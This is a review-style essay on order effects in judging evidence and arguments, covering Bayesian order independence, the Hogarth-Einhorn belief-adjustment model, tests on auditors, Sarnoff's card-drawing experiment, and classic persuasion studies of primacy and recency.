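# Order effects in judging arguments, and whether reflection brings judgements together

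## The question and the standard of order independence

People usually take in an argument piece by piece, hearing a reason, then an objection, then a reply. Psychologists, philosophers and economists have asked whether the order of the pieces changes the verdict, and whether further thought or discussion brings different people's verdicts together.

Suppose that a town plans to charge cars for entering its centre. Two residents, Ada and Ben, have no view on the plan, and both read the same six arguments, three for it and three against. Ada reads the supporting arguments first and finishes mildly in favour. Ben reads the opposing arguments first and finishes mildly against. If the two are otherwise alike, their judgements show an order effect, which is a difference in final judgement that comes only from the order in which people met the same material. This one is a primacy effect, because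 the earlier material had more influence. If Ada and Ben had each sided with the arguments they read last, it would have been a recency effect, in which later material has more influence. Ada's judgement alone could not reveal an order effect, because finding one requires comparing judgements formed after different orders.

Two details of the set-up matter a good deal in the research. First, Ada and Ben read their six arguments in chunks, meaning blocks that an editor had grouped and labelled by side, rather than mixed together without labels. Second, they gave one verdict at the end, which psychologists call an end-of-sequence judgement. In step-by-step judgement, a person gives a fresh judgement after each item. Qiao and Lagnado's *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* applies these terms to criminal trials. In the UK, the defendant may address the court last before the verdict. In the US, the government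 typically argues first, the defence responds, and the government then gives a final rebuttal. If speaking last carries extra weight, this would tend to favour the defence in the UK and the prosecution in the US.

### The Bayesian benchmark

To call any of this a fault one needs a standard, and the usual one is Bayes' rule, the rule of probability theory for revising a belief on new evidence. It is easiest to follow in odds. Odds state a probability as a ratio, so that a probability of 3/4 is odds of 3 to 1. The strength of an item of evidence is its likelihood ratio: the probability of meeting that item if the claim is true, divided by the probability of meeting it if the claim is false. For two items,

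final odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of item 1 × likelihood ratio of item 2.

This simple form assumes that the items are independent once one fixes whether the claim is true.

Suppose two readers start at even odds, 1 to 1, on the claim that the town's charge would shorten journeys, and see the same two pieces of evidence in opposite orders. A favourable trial in a similar town is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false (likelihood ratio 3), and a discouraging traffic survey is half as likely (likelihood ratio 1/2). The reader who sees the trial first moves to 3 to 1, and the survey then halves the odds to 3 to 2. The reader who sees the survey first moves to 1 to 2, and the trial then triples the odds to 3 to 2. Both finish at a probability of 60%. After the first item they were at 75% and 33%, and neither was making a mistake, because they had seen different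 evidence.

The order of multiplication doesn't affect the result. *Commutativity of probabilistic belief revision* (2025) proves the general version, that updating a probability distribution on one piece of evidence and then another gives the same distribution as updating in the reverse order. Applied to people, order independence requires that the same evidence lead to the same final belief in whatever order it arrives. Kelly, in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, calls this the Commutativity of Evidence Principle and shows why it is compelling with the example of a dogmatist, who treats whatever he already believes as grounds for dismissing evidence against it. If he consults two equally reliable authorities who contradict each other, he ends up believing whichever he visited first, even if he chose that one because the office was nearer.

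Rules that look much more sensible than the dogmatist's can fail too. MYCIN, an early medical expert system, measured the strength of evidence with "certainty factors". On their original definition, a positive factor is the fraction of the remaining distance to certainty that the evidence covers, and a negative factor is the fraction of the current probability that it removes. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (2013) works through a case with a starting probability of 0.4, a positive factor of 0.7 and a negative one of 0.5. With the positive item first, the probability rises to 0.82 and then falls to 0.41. With the negative item first, it falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.76. The order alone determines whether the final probability is above or below one half.

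Splitting the difference with people who disagree has the same defect. Someone 80% sure of a claim who meets a peer at 40% moves to 60%, and on meeting a second peer at 20% moves to 40%. Had the second peer come first, the stops would have been 50% and then 45%. Gardiner, in *The Commutativity of Evidence*, presses this problem against the view that one should adjust towards each disagreeing peer, at least as its defenders usually understand it. Averaging all three opinions at once would avoid it. In both examples the person moves some fraction of the way from wherever he now stands, and so the latest item leaves the larger mark. (The belief-adjustment model, a psychological account of step-by-step judgement, has people revising in a similar way.)

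Order independence is a modest test, since a reader who ignores all six arguments passes it. Sarnoff (2025), in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, separates it from a further Bayesian requirement, prior sufficiency, under which the latest belief should sum up everything learned so far. A manager who is equally confident in a long-standing employee and a new hire should then react identically to the same piece of work from each. She could violate this requirement and still satisfy order independence.

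The harder question is what counts as the same evidence, and it is central to a dispute over Jeffrey conditionalisation, a rule for evidence that is itself uncertain. Suppose a first glance at a cloth in poor light leaves someone 70% sure that it is green, and a second glance leaves her 40% sure. Under Jeffrey's rule she finishes at 40%, but if the two inputs are reversed, she finishes at 70%. Kelly notes that several philosophers reject the rule for this reason, while Lange accepts order independence and denies that the rule violates it. They disagree about whether a glance that leaves her at 40% is the same experience when it comes second as when it comes first.

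### When order may properly matter

Sometimes the order of statements is information. In an example from *Commutativity of probabilistic belief revision*, "Alice is sick" followed by "Bob visits Alice" makes Bob look kind. He looks less kind if the visit is mentioned first, because readers assume it came before the illness and perhaps caused it. That inference is often reasonable, since people tend to describe events in the order they happened. Similarly, an advocate's choice of opening argument is a clue to which argument the advocate thinks is strongest, unless a coin toss decided the order. Experimenters assign orders at random, but participants who don't know that may still read meaning into the sequence.

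In hearsay, by contrast, the order of the witnesses is part of what happened. Phillips and Hahn (2025), in *Order Effects in Evidence Chains*, apply Bayes' rule to testimony that passes from one witness to another and ask what happens when two witnesses of different reliability swap places. In an invented example, the first witness always passes on what they see or hear, but also makes a report 20% of the time when there is nothing to pass on. The second never invents a report, but passes on what they see or hear only 60% of the time. If the first witness observes and the second relays, a report reaches the court with probability 0.6 if the event happened and 0.12 if it did not, a likelihood ratio of 5. With the roles reversed, the probabilities are 0.68 and 0.2 and the ratio drops to 3.4, so a juror is right to treat the two chains differently.

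When items of evidence are dependent, their order can change how much each one should move a judgement, but not where the judgement should end up. Suppose two newspapers print the same agency report, which has a likelihood ratio of 3. Whichever paper Ada reads first should triple her odds, and the other should leave them unchanged. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) states the general point that a rational receiver entirely discounts the second of two perfectly correlated messages. Ada is therefore right not to respond to the second paper, though this can look like stubbornness to someone watching her step-by-step judgements. Her odds end up tripled in either order, as long as she weighs each item in light of those before it.

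An earlier step can also change what a later one means. If an argument opens by defining "resident" to include everyone who works in the town, then "most residents support the charge" means something different from what a reader would otherwise assume. If a reader who meets the definition last goes back and rereads the claim, the order should not affect her judgement, but many readers will not go back.

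The same can happen with objections. Kelly imagines Cebes, who is confident that the soul is not immortal, listening to Socrates argue that it is. If Cebes reasons that the argument must be bad because its conclusion is false, he is reasoning like the dogmatist. But his disbelief may instead lead him to examine the argument more closely and find a real equivocation that a neutral listener would have missed. His rejection is then sound, even though he would not have reached it without his earlier opinion. The same applies to finding rival explanations for a statistic. How far a fact supports a hypothesis depends on which alternatives one knows of, and people look for alternatives mostly when the fact is unwelcome. Two people can thus receive the same data in opposite orders and end up with different evidence in the broad sense, which includes the flaws and alternatives each has noticed. Kelly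 concludes that order independence still holds for evidence in this broad sense, and that both people may be reasonable.

This is a good defence of the individual reasoner, but Kelly adds that anyone who knows about the tendency should be less confident of the beliefs it is likely to have favoured. The defence also leaves order independence as a requirement for people who have ended up with both the same data and the same alternatives in view. Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, finds it hard to accept that belief could depend on whether a person became aware of new possibilities before or after getting the evidence.

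In studies of case judgements, people often judge each case as it comes, so someone who judges a case after seeing another has seen more than someone who judges it first. A difference between their judgements therefore need not violate order independence. Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, distinguish "genuine" ordering effects from "updating effects" and argue that an updating effect alone is not a reason to think a judgement unreliable. They think it would be too hasty to assume that the earlier case is irrelevant to the later one.

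### What "reflection helps" can mean

Reflection is deliberate further thought about a question, before or after a first judgement. The claim that reflection helps conflates three possible gains, none of which guarantees the others: people agree more, their verdicts stop depending on the order of the arguments, or their verdicts are more often right.

Suppose the charge would in fact shorten journeys, and four readers each state how probable they think this is. Two read the supporting chunk first, and two read the opposing chunk first. A reader's verdict is right if the stated probability is above 50%. The table gives their starting judgements and three ways reflection might change them. Each reader can stand for a large group, so chance differences between individuals do not matter.

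| | Support first | Opposition first | Widest gap | Difference between order averages | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reflection | 40%, 80% | 20%, 60% | 60 points | 20 points | 2 of 4 |
| More agreement only | 60%, 60% | 40%, 40% | 20 points | 20 points | 2 of 4 |
| No order effect only | 20%, 80% | 40%, 60% | 60 points | 0 points | 2 of 4 |
| More right verdicts only | 55%, 95% | 35%, 75% | 60 points | 20 points | 3 of 4 |

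Agreement, order independence and accuracy are not fully separate. If all four readers came to hold exactly the same probability, the order effect would also have to vanish. If accuracy is scored by squared distance from the truth, the row with more agreement would count as a small gain in accuracy, because moving scattered estimates to their average lowers the mean squared error. Still, measuring one of these properties does not measure the others. Convergence, the movement of judgements towards one another, is especially easy to mistake for progress, since a group whose members all read the same chunk first may agree because they share a primacy effect.

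Freedom from order effects does not guarantee agreement either, even among perfect Bayesians. If one reader starts with prior odds of 4 to 1 and another with 1 to 4, and both see the trial and the survey from the earlier example, they still disagree afterwards. Their final odds are 6 to 1 and 3 to 8, whichever order they see the evidence in.

### What different kinds of evidence can measure

Urn tasks come closest to covering order effects, agreement between people and accuracy together. In Sarnoff's version, people guess a hidden state from a series of signals whose reliability the experimenter has set. The experimenter can reverse the signals, compare people's answers with one another, and compare each answer with the one Bayes' rule gives. Accuracy here means closeness to what the evidence warrants, since a correct answer of 60% will still favour the wrong state four times in ten. However,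 signals such as coloured balls are simpler than arguments, which can redefine a term or provoke an objection.

Persuasion experiments present real arguments, either in chunks or mixed together, and can isolate an order effect by assigning the order at random. They can also record whether readers' judgements move closer together. But when the question is whether a policy is good, there is no known correct answer to check those judgements against. If the same arguments lead to a plain yes in one order and a plain no in the other, at least one verdict is wrong, but the experiment does not show which.

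Studies of philosophers have the same gap. Philosophers often test a theory against case judgements, which are verdicts on particular real or imagined cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) gives the example of a surgeon who could save five patients by killing one healthy visitor for the organs. Most people sense that this is wrong, which counts against the theory that the right act is whichever maximises well-being. Researchers can check whether such verdicts shift with order and whether experts' verdicts shift less, but they cannot mark the verdicts right or wrong without taking a side in the dispute. Agreement among experts gives a verdict little support if their theories have already shaped their verdicts, a worry known as theory contamination.

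Experiments that make people think longer can check accuracy when the task is a logic problem, but not when it is a moral dilemma, which has no correct answer that the experimenter can look up. In group discussions, experimenters can observe directly whether judgements converge, and if the members are forecasting events, the outcomes eventually show how accurate they were. But the order of arguments in a live discussion emerges as people talk, so experimenters cannot repeat the same discussion with the order reversed.

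Researchers can answer all of these questions for reasoners defined by a mathematical model. *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* shows that two ideally rational agents who share an endless, growing stream of evidence may still move further apart. Only experiments can show how closely real people resemble such agents.

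## A model of step-by-step judgement and its tests

The belief-adjustment model is a formula for how people revise a belief one item at a time. The psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn set it out in *Order effects in belief updating* (1992), and other researchers have since tested it on students, auditors and tax advisers. The person in the model holds a degree of belief between 0 and 1, shifts it when an item of evidence arrives, and meets the next item from the new position. At each step,

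new belief = old belief + weight × (value of the evidence − reference point).

In the simplest case people treat each item as either for or against the claim. The evidence then has a value between −1 and +1, and the reference point is 0. A supporting item raises the belief and an opposing one lowers it, but the size of the shift depends on where the belief already stands:

weight of an opposing item = sensitivity to negative evidence × old belief

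weight of a supporting item = sensitivity to positive evidence × (1 − old belief).

The two sensitivities differ from person to person and lie between 0 and 1. Someone whose belief is at 0.9 lowers it a lot after an opposing item and raises it only a little after a supporting one. This is partly a mathematical device to keep the belief between 0 and 1, but Hogarth and Einhorn also meant it to describe how people think. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *INFORMATION SEQUENCE, RESPONSE MODE AND ASSET VALUATION JUDGMENT*, describe it as a contrast or surprise effect, in which bad news lowers a high opinion more than a low one.

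Suppose Ada starts with a belief of 0.5 and is fully sensitive to both kinds of evidence. She reads a supporting argument worth +0.5 and an opposing one worth −0.5. If the supporting argument comes first, its weight is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and her belief rises by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to 0.75. The opposing argument then has a weight of 0.75, so her belief falls by 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 to 0.375. If the opposing argument comes first, her belief falls to 0.25, the supporting argument then has a weight of 0.75, and she finishes at 0.625. Although the arguments are equally strong, she sides with whichever she read last, which is a recency effect.

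With a reference point of 0, a supporting item closes a fixed fraction of the gap between the belief and certainty, and an opposing item removes a fixed fraction of the belief. The final beliefs from the two orders differ by the product of these fractions, here 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, whatever the starting belief. Strong opposed items therefore produce a large recency effect and weak ones almost none. With values of +0.1 and −0.1, Ada's two possible final beliefs would differ by only 0.01. Two items on the same side produce no order effect, because closing half the gap and then a fifth of what remains leaves the same gap as closing a fifth and then half.

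The model departs most from Bayes' rule when belief is high. In the model, an opposing argument lowers belief more the higher the belief is, whereas a Bayesian who is nearly certain moves very little. An item with a likelihood ratio of 1/3 takes a Bayesian from 50% to 25%, the same drop the opposing argument causes in Ada when she reads it first. At 99%, that item would take a Bayesian only to 97%, but the formula would take Ada to just under 50%.

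### When the model predicts recency and when primacy

The formula describes step-by-step judgement. When people answer only once, at the end of a short and simple series, Hogarth and Einhorn expected something different. People form an impression from the early items and then make a single adjustment for the rest, which tends to be too small, and the result is primacy. If the items are complicated, people can't hold them all in mind. They revise as they go even though nobody has asked for a running judgement, and recency returns. In a long series people tire and become less sensitive to later items, which pulls towards primacy in either response mode. For series that mix supporting and opposing items, the predictions are:

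| Series | Judgement after each item | One judgement at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Short, simple | Recency | Primacy |
| Short, complex | Recency | Recency |
| Long | Pull towards primacy | Pull towards primacy |

The model firmly predicts primacy in only one of the four cases with a short series. In a long series, the outcome of step-by-step judgement depends on how quickly sensitivity falls, because the contrast effect still favours the latest item. The model therefore does not support a general rule that first impressions have the most influence.

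These predictions assume that people sort each item into for or against. When they instead estimate a quantity, such as a colleague's competence, they compare each item with their current belief, so a fairly good report can lower a very high opinion. Each item pulls the belief towards its own value, much as when someone splits the difference with one peer after another, and recency can appear even when every item is favourable.

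How finely information is divided can also affect people's beliefs. Kieren, Mertes and Weber (2024), in *Information Partitioning, Learning, and Beliefs*, gave people the same information either in small, frequent pieces or in larger, less frequent ones. With the small pieces, people became too sensitive to recent signals, held less accurate beliefs and remembered the information less well.

### Tests on auditors and tax advisers

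Auditors revise their opinion of a client's accounts as they gather evidence piece by piece, so the formula might be expected to fit their work. Ashton and Ashton tested an earlier version of the model in 1988 and found that experienced auditors behaved as it predicted, though in deliberately simple settings. Tubbs, Messier and Knechel (1990), in *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process*, used richer audit scenarios in four experiments with 251 experienced auditors. When the evidence was all positive or all negative, order had no significant effect. With two items pointing in opposite directions, order mattered if the auditors gave a judgement after each item but not if they gave a single judgement at the end. With four mixed items, order mattered in both conditions, and the later items had more influence.

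These results support the model in its simplest case, step-by-step judgement. The end-of-sequence results are harder to interpret. When auditors saw two items and made one final judgement, the model predicted primacy if they found the case simple and recency if they found it complex, but neither effect was significant. Perhaps some auditors showed primacy and others recency. Even so, there was no overall primacy effect in the condition where the model most allows for one.

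Experience did not protect these auditors from order effects, and it may have made tax advisers more susceptible to them. Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts (1992), in *Tax Professionals Belief Revision*, asked tax professionals to judge ambiguous tax treatments, and varied both the order of the information and the treatment that the client preferred. Order affected the experienced advisers but the client's preference did not, while the reverse was true of the inexperienced advisers. Experience seems to have freed advisers from the client's influence but not from the effect of order, although the client's wishes may also have swayed the novices so much that order had little left to change.

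In *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence*, Tubbs, Gaeth and colleagues (1993) trained people to understand the task and assess the items of evidence, and still found significant recency. The effect grew as two opposed items moved further apart in value, as the product of fractions above implies. However, the difference in value mainly determined the size of the effect even when both items were on the same side, where the formula with a reference point of 0 predicts no order effect. People may have been averaging, moving part of the way towards each new item, rather than adding up points for and against.

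Recency effects also appear outside accounting. Schreiner et al. (2024), in *Time for an update*, gave people fictitious hypotheses followed by a series of fictitious study results, and found that participants gave the latest study more weight than the earlier ones. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, used a setup closer to a debate, in which two speakers took turns showing evidence about a set of five sticks. One was biased towards making the sticks seem long, the other short. Participants gave more weight to the second speaker, most clearly when the two pieces of evidence were equally strong.

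### Whether confidence removes the effect

Confidence might reduce the order effect, even if experience doesn't reliably do so. *Human Belief Revision and the Order Effect* (Wang, Zhang and Johnson, 2000) argues that people with little relevant experience have low confidence in their current belief, and so overreact to each new item. As they learn how the environment works, they should react more realistically and the order effect should fade.

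The 140 undergraduates played the commanding officer of a naval ship deciding whether an aircraft on the radar was friendly or hostile. They received two clues, which were whether the aircraft was on a commercial air route and whether it gave a friendly reply to a warning. The students stated a belief from 0 to 100 before the clues and after each one. They completed four blocks of 36 training trials, in which they could learn the aircraft's true identity, and took a short test without feedback before the training and after each block.

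Before training, a favourable clue followed by an unfavourable one left the average belief at 41.9, while the reverse order left it at 50.8. This recency effect was still there after the first block of training, but by the third it had disappeared, whether friendly aircraft made up a quarter, a half or three quarters of the training cases. The students also partly learned these proportions. By the end, their average belief before seeing any clue was about 69 where three quarters of the aircraft were friendly, and about 40 where a quarter were.

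Wang and colleagues inferred confidence from the amount of practice rather than measuring it. They found that beliefs swung less from clue to clue as training went on, significantly so in two of the three groups. They took this as a sign of more realistic reactions, but participants may just have become more reluctant to change their beliefs. In the belief-adjustment formula, halving both sensitivities cuts the difference between the two orders to a quarter, so this reluctance alone would shrink the order effect, even if participants had learned nothing about how much the clues are worth.

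They reproduced the decline with a computer model called UEcho, a network in which hypotheses and evidence that fit together strengthen one another. As the network gains experience, the activation of its nodes decays more slowly, its sensitivities to positive and negative evidence fall, and its hypotheses acquire some support of their own from past cases. The simulated gap between the two orders started much too large, at 53 points before training, about six times the gap among the students. By the last block, it had fallen to between 0.8 and 2.5 points, depending on the proportion of friendly aircraft.

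*Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010) later reported the opposite result with a very similar task. In its three experiments, people learned from a series of trials to classify planes as hostile or commercial from their route and identification, and the recency effect remained. The type of problem can't easily explain why the naval students' results differed, so whether the effect fades may depend on details of the training or of how people report their beliefs.

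Morton (1993), in *Order effects in auditors' internal control judgments*, predicted that confidence would weaken recency and even turn it into primacy, because a confident person would hold on to the belief she had already formed. Morton built this into the belief-adjustment model and tested it on 85 experienced auditors and 50 auditing students, who judged whether a company's internal controls would prevent or detect a serious misstatement in its accounts. Half of the items described strengths and half weaknesses, and some participants saw a longer series than others. The predictions held for the students but not for the experienced auditors, who showed either recency or no order effect.

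So confidence may matter for people who are new to a task, but there is little sign that it makes professionals stick to their first impression. In *Belief Revision in Accounting*, Kahle, Pinsker and Pennington (2005) reviewed tests of the model across auditing, tax and financial accounting, and found mixed results. Most of the studies examined one influence at a time, which is a serious gap because the model's predictions depend on combinations of response mode, length and complexity.

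### Sarnoff's card experiment

In most of these tests the true strength of the evidence is unknown, and most compare group averages. Sarnoff avoided both problems in the 2025 experiment on prior sufficiency. The experiment used two decks of ten cards, one mostly blue and one mostly orange. A wheel selected a deck at random, and each participant drew four cards from it, returning each card before drawing the next. After every card, participants stated the probability that it came from each deck, and truthful answers earned higher expected pay. The majority colour made up 60% of the deck in one treatment, which made each card weak evidence, and 80% in another, which made each card strong evidence.

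Each participant saw the same set of cards in several orders. Under Bayes' rule, only the difference between the numbers of blue and orange cards matters, so two blue cards and one orange card, in any order, should leave the same belief as a single blue card. The table gives the average probability participants assigned to the blue deck in the weak-card treatment, with answers for mostly orange series converted to the equivalent answers for mostly blue ones. Sarnoff did not test the belief-adjustment formula itself. The third column shows the formula's results with full sensitivity and card values of +0.2 and −0.2, which give the correct 60% after one blue card.

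| Order of cards | Bayes' rule | Belief-adjustment formula | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange, blue, blue | 60% | 61.6% | 62.8% |
| Blue, orange, blue | 60% | 58.4% | 62.6% |
| Blue, blue, orange | 60% | 54.4% | 53.8% |
| Blue, orange, blue, blue | 69.2% | 66.7% | 71.6% |
| Blue, blue, orange, blue | 69.2% | 63.5% | 72.7% |
| Blue, blue, blue, orange | 69.2% | 59.5% | 62.0% |

Under the formula, the belief falls steadily as the orange card moves later in the series. Real participants' average answer was about 9 or 10 points lower when the orange card came last, but its position otherwise made almost no difference. One more blue card undid this overreaction, bringing people back into line with those who had seen the orange card earlier. Strong cards produced a similar but larger effect, a drop of about 15 points after four cards.

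Even this average is misleading, because few people's answers matched it. Sarnoff used a statistical method to sort participants into two groups by their answers. With weak cards, 14 of 47 people (30%) fell into a group whose answers were on average 38 points lower when the orange card came last of four. The other 33 showed no significant order effect. With strong cards, 11 of 48 (23%) fell into the order-sensitive group, and the drop was 57 points. People in this minority often ended up below 50%, favouring the orange deck even though three of the four cards were blue.

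Sorting people by their answers tends to exaggerate the contrast between groups. But people who overreacted after three cards also tended to overreact after four, with a correlation of 0.72, so the difference between individuals looks real. The shares come from a somewhat selected sample, because Sarnoff had planned in advance to exclude anyone who made basic mistakes, such as moving in the wrong direction or not moving at all, in at least half of their decisions. This removed about a fifth of the participants in these two treatments.

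A moderate average order effect among auditors could come from a similar split, with most of them unaffected and a few changing sides. If everyone is slightly biased towards the last item, order decides only close cases. But if a quarter of people shift by 40 points, order can decide a quarter of individual verdicts even when the evidence is fairly clear.

### A belief formed in sequence is not just a number

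The second part of the experiment tested prior sufficiency, the requirement that the current belief sum up everything learned so far. Suppose a participant put the chance of the blue deck at 70% after three cards, then drew a blue card and gave a new estimate. In a later one-shot task, Sarnoff told her the chance was 70% and asked what she would believe after a single blue card. If only the current belief and the new card matter, her two answers should match.

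After four cards ending in blue, people's answers were on average 6.9 points higher than their matching one-shot answers with weak cards, and 13.6 points higher with strong ones. Among the majority who showed no order effect, beliefs formed in sequence were more extreme than one-shot beliefs regardless of the order. With strong cards, the extra movement brought people closer to what the evidence warranted, since their answers after a series ending in blue averaged about 87%, still below the correct 94%.

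The minority broke the requirement in a different way. When the orange card came last, their answers in the weak-card treatment were 19 points lower than in the one-shot task, where they started from the same belief and saw the same card. This counts against the belief-adjustment model as well as Bayes' rule. The model attributes recency to the height of the current belief, so an orange card should lower a high belief just as much when the experimenter supplies that belief. But the minority reacted far more strongly when the card interrupted a series they had watched.

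The one-shot tasks differed in format from the series, which could have affected the results. They always came after the series, and participants had to give answers for both possible colours before seeing the card. Sarnoff therefore ran further treatments in which the wheel already included the first card's worth of information, so participants began at 60% or 80% without drawing a card. In series ending in blue, those who had started from even chances and drawn every card still finished 4 to 5 points higher than those who had begun at 60% or 80%.

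Sarnoff suggests that people look at the whole collection of cards rather than revising their last answer. The correct belief is the same after two blue cards as after three blue and one orange, but the majority answered about 7 points higher after the longer series. When the colours were balanced, most of them correctly said 50%. They seem to have treated a larger number of cards as better evidence whenever the cards favoured one side. Unlike a speech, the screen kept everything earlier in view, which made this kind of counting easy and probably helped the majority to avoid order effects.

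### When a signal breaks a run

In *Can Agents Add and Subtract When Forming Beliefs?*, Kieren, Müller-Dethard and Weber (2021) offer an explanation, based on attention, for why the last card matters so much to some people. In four experiments with more than 2,000 participants, people watched an asset's price go up or down and judged whether the asset was good or bad. A signal that broke a run of signals in the other direction had about four times the effect that Bayes' rule allows. People were more confident after three good signals than after four good signals and one bad one, although the balance of evidence is the same.

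The overreaction occurred only after at least two matching signals in a row. It did not require an extreme belief, which again fits badly with a weight that depends on how high the belief is. People correctly cancelled good and bad signals that alternated, and underreacted when signals kept pointing the same way. But Sarnoff found an 8-point order effect after just two opposed cards, so such a run may strengthen the overreaction without being necessary. She also reports that a 2025 paper by Kieren and co-authors found the same recovery she did, with people returning roughly to their earlier belief after the next signal.

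To test whether people were expecting trends or reversals, the experimenters ran a version in which participants knew the future outcomes, and the pattern remained. In another version, they measured response times. People spent longer on a signal that contradicted a run, especially a long one, and less and less time on matching signals as a run continued. On this account, people think little about evidence while it agrees with them, then think hard about the exception and give it too much weight because they are attending to it.

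The same paper reports a similar pattern in the share prices of more than 1,400 US firms between 2009 and 2020. Prices reacted more strongly to an earnings surprise that went against the firm's previous surprises than to one in the same direction. This is weaker evidence than the experiments, because a reversal in a firm's earnings surprises may reflect a real change in its prospects, whereas the orange cards came from a fixed deck.

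### What card draws leave out

Sarnoff's participants knew exactly how strong each card was, but a reader has to judge how strong an argument is, and what she has just read may affect her judgement. Suppose that an argument that the town's charge would shorten journeys has little effect on Ben's verdict. He may think the argument poor because he has just read a good objection to it, or he may rate it as highly as Ada does but let it affect his verdict less. In the belief-adjustment formula, the first possibility changes the value of the evidence and the second changes its weight, but Ben's final verdict looks the same either way. An experimenter could ask other people to rate each argument on its own, but those ratings may not hold for someone who has just read the opposing case.

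Using cards of equal strength also makes mistakes easy to identify. If three are blue and one is orange, nobody should favour the orange deck. But with arguments, one good objection can rightly outweigh three supporting points. A reader who changes sides after the fourth argument may be making the same mistake as Sarnoff's minority, or she may have found a decisive objection that would have persuaded her just as much if she had read it first.

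## Persuasion experiments with opposing blocks of argument

In the 1920s the psychologist Frederick Lund proposed a "law of primacy in persuasion", under which the side that presents its case first has the advantage. *Verbal Ability, Argument Order, and Attitude Formation* (Mozuraitis, Chambers and Daneman, 2016) describes his experiment, in which participants read a block of arguments for one side and then a block for the other. The topics were equal political rights, protective tariffs and monogamous marriage. Participants stated their attitude before reading, after the first block and after the second. On all three topics, the first block influenced their final attitude more than the second did.

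Lund asked for a judgement between presenting the two sides, so his experiment used step-by-step judgement, for which the belief-adjustment model predicts recency. Other researchers did find recency. In 1950 Howard Cromwell tested attitudes to federal medical care and to compulsory arbitration of labour disputes. The second side had more influence when both sides' arguments were strong, but order made no difference when both were weak. This fits the belief-adjustment formula well, since the recency effect it predicts grows with the strength of the opposing arguments.

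By 1957 there were enough conflicting results for the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues to devote a book to them, *The Order of Presentation in Persuasion*. The encyclopedia article *Primacy/Recency Effects* reports that many studies found primacy, others found recency, and some found neither. In the book, Hovland and Wallace Mandell reviewed the earlier experiments and concluded that the law of primacy does not always hold. They also pointed out that the experiments had used different attitude scales, measured attitudes at different times, and covered topics that mattered more to some audiences than to others. Later researchers deliberately varied two of these factors, timing and personal relevance.

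### Delays between the two sides

In 1959, Norman Miller and Donald Campbell varied the timing of both the arguments and the judgement. LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects* says they used an edited transcript of a lawsuit over a defective vaporiser. They put all the material supporting the plaintiff in one long block and all the material supporting the defendant in another. Some participants received the second block straight after the first, and others received it a week later. Some gave their judgement immediately after the second block, while others waited another week.

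The experiment was based on the idea that persuasion should follow memory. The side that comes first has a small lasting advantage, because people learn it without a rival account in mind. But people forget quickly at first and slowly afterwards, so they remember a block they have just heard much better than one from a week earlier. The table combines Miller and Campbell's results with invented memory strengths. A block's strength starts at 100 and falls to 95 by the time a second block has followed it, to 30 after a week and to 25 after two weeks. The first block also gets a fixed bonus of 5.

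| Gap between blocks | Wait before judgement | First block | Second block | Order effect found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 95 + 5 = 100 | 100 | Neither |
| None | One week | 30 + 5 = 35 | 30 | Primacy |
| One week | None | 30 + 5 = 35 | 100 | Recency |
| One week | One week | 25 + 5 = 30 | 30 | Neither |

A week's gap between the two speeches therefore favours the second speaker, but only if the audience decides right after the second speech. If both sides speak on the same day and the audience decides a week later, the first speaker gains. These differences in timing could explain some of the disagreement among the early studies.

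Whether memory is the cause is less clear. If people judge by the arguments they can recall, those who recall mostly the latest arguments should show the most recency. Mozuraitis and colleagues tested this with students who read both sides of two policy questions, and found that neither how much the students recalled nor how far their recall favoured the later side significantly changed the order effect. The recall test came after the attitude questions and gave the students a heading for each issue, so it may have been a poor measure of what they had in mind when they formed their opinions.

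The first row of the table applies to someone who reads an article presenting both sides and makes up her mind straight away. Miller and Campbell found no order effect on average in this case. But if some readers favour the side they read first and others the side they read second, the two effects can cancel out in the average. Later experiments suggest that readers do differ in this way.

### Personal relevance and the amount of thought

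Haugtvedt and Wegener (1994), in *Message Order Effects in Persuasion*, proposed that the direction of the order effect depends on how much people think about the arguments. In two experiments they gave people opposing messages and varied both their order and how personally relevant the topic was. High relevance, which makes people think more about what they read, led to primacy, while low relevance led to recency. They argued that this could explain the conflicting results of earlier studies, since some had used topics that the audience cared about and others had not.

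The usual explanation gives each half of the result a different cause. Someone who thinks hard about the first message forms an opinion before the second one arrives. She then looks for confirmation of that opinion in the second message and discounts what goes against it. Someone who isn't thinking much has no opinion until the experimenter asks for one, and then relies on whatever is freshest in memory, which would explain why these readers followed the last message. On this account, the primacy effect comes from effort, although people often attribute the power of first impressions to laziness.

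Relevance could also have influenced attitudes through self-interest, since students may well dislike a new requirement more if it will apply to them. But self-interest should push attitudes in the same direction whichever message comes first, so it would not by itself create a difference between the two orders.

The primacy effect can also be read more charitably, along the lines of Kelly's defence of Cebes. A person who thinks hard about the first message may come up with further reasons of her own and then notice real faults in the second. An experiment that records only attitudes can't distinguish this from plain bias. To tell them apart, researchers would have to find out what people thought while reading, and whether the faults they found in the second message were real.

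### Labelled blocks reverse the effect of thinking harder

In Haugtvedt and Wegener's experiments, each side presented its case in one piece. In 2001, Richard Petty, Zakary Tormala, Chris Hawkins and Duane Wegener tested whether the effect of thought depended on chunking, meaning how far the arguments are grouped and labelled by side.

In both of their studies, participants read arguments for and against a hypothetical exam policy. The order and format of the arguments varied. The arguments came in labelled groups in the chunked format but not in the unchunked one. To capture motivation to think, Study 1 used perceived personal relevance, as Haugtvedt and Wegener had done. Study 2 used need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much a person enjoys and seeks effortful thinking. The questionnaire asks people how well statements such as "Thinking is not my idea of fun" describe them.

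When arguments were chunked into labelled blocks, people who were more motivated to think were more susceptible to primacy (favouring what they read first) than less motivated people, as in the 1994 result. When arguments were not chunked, the more motivated people were more susceptible to recency (favouring what they read last). This reversal appeared with both measures of motivation.

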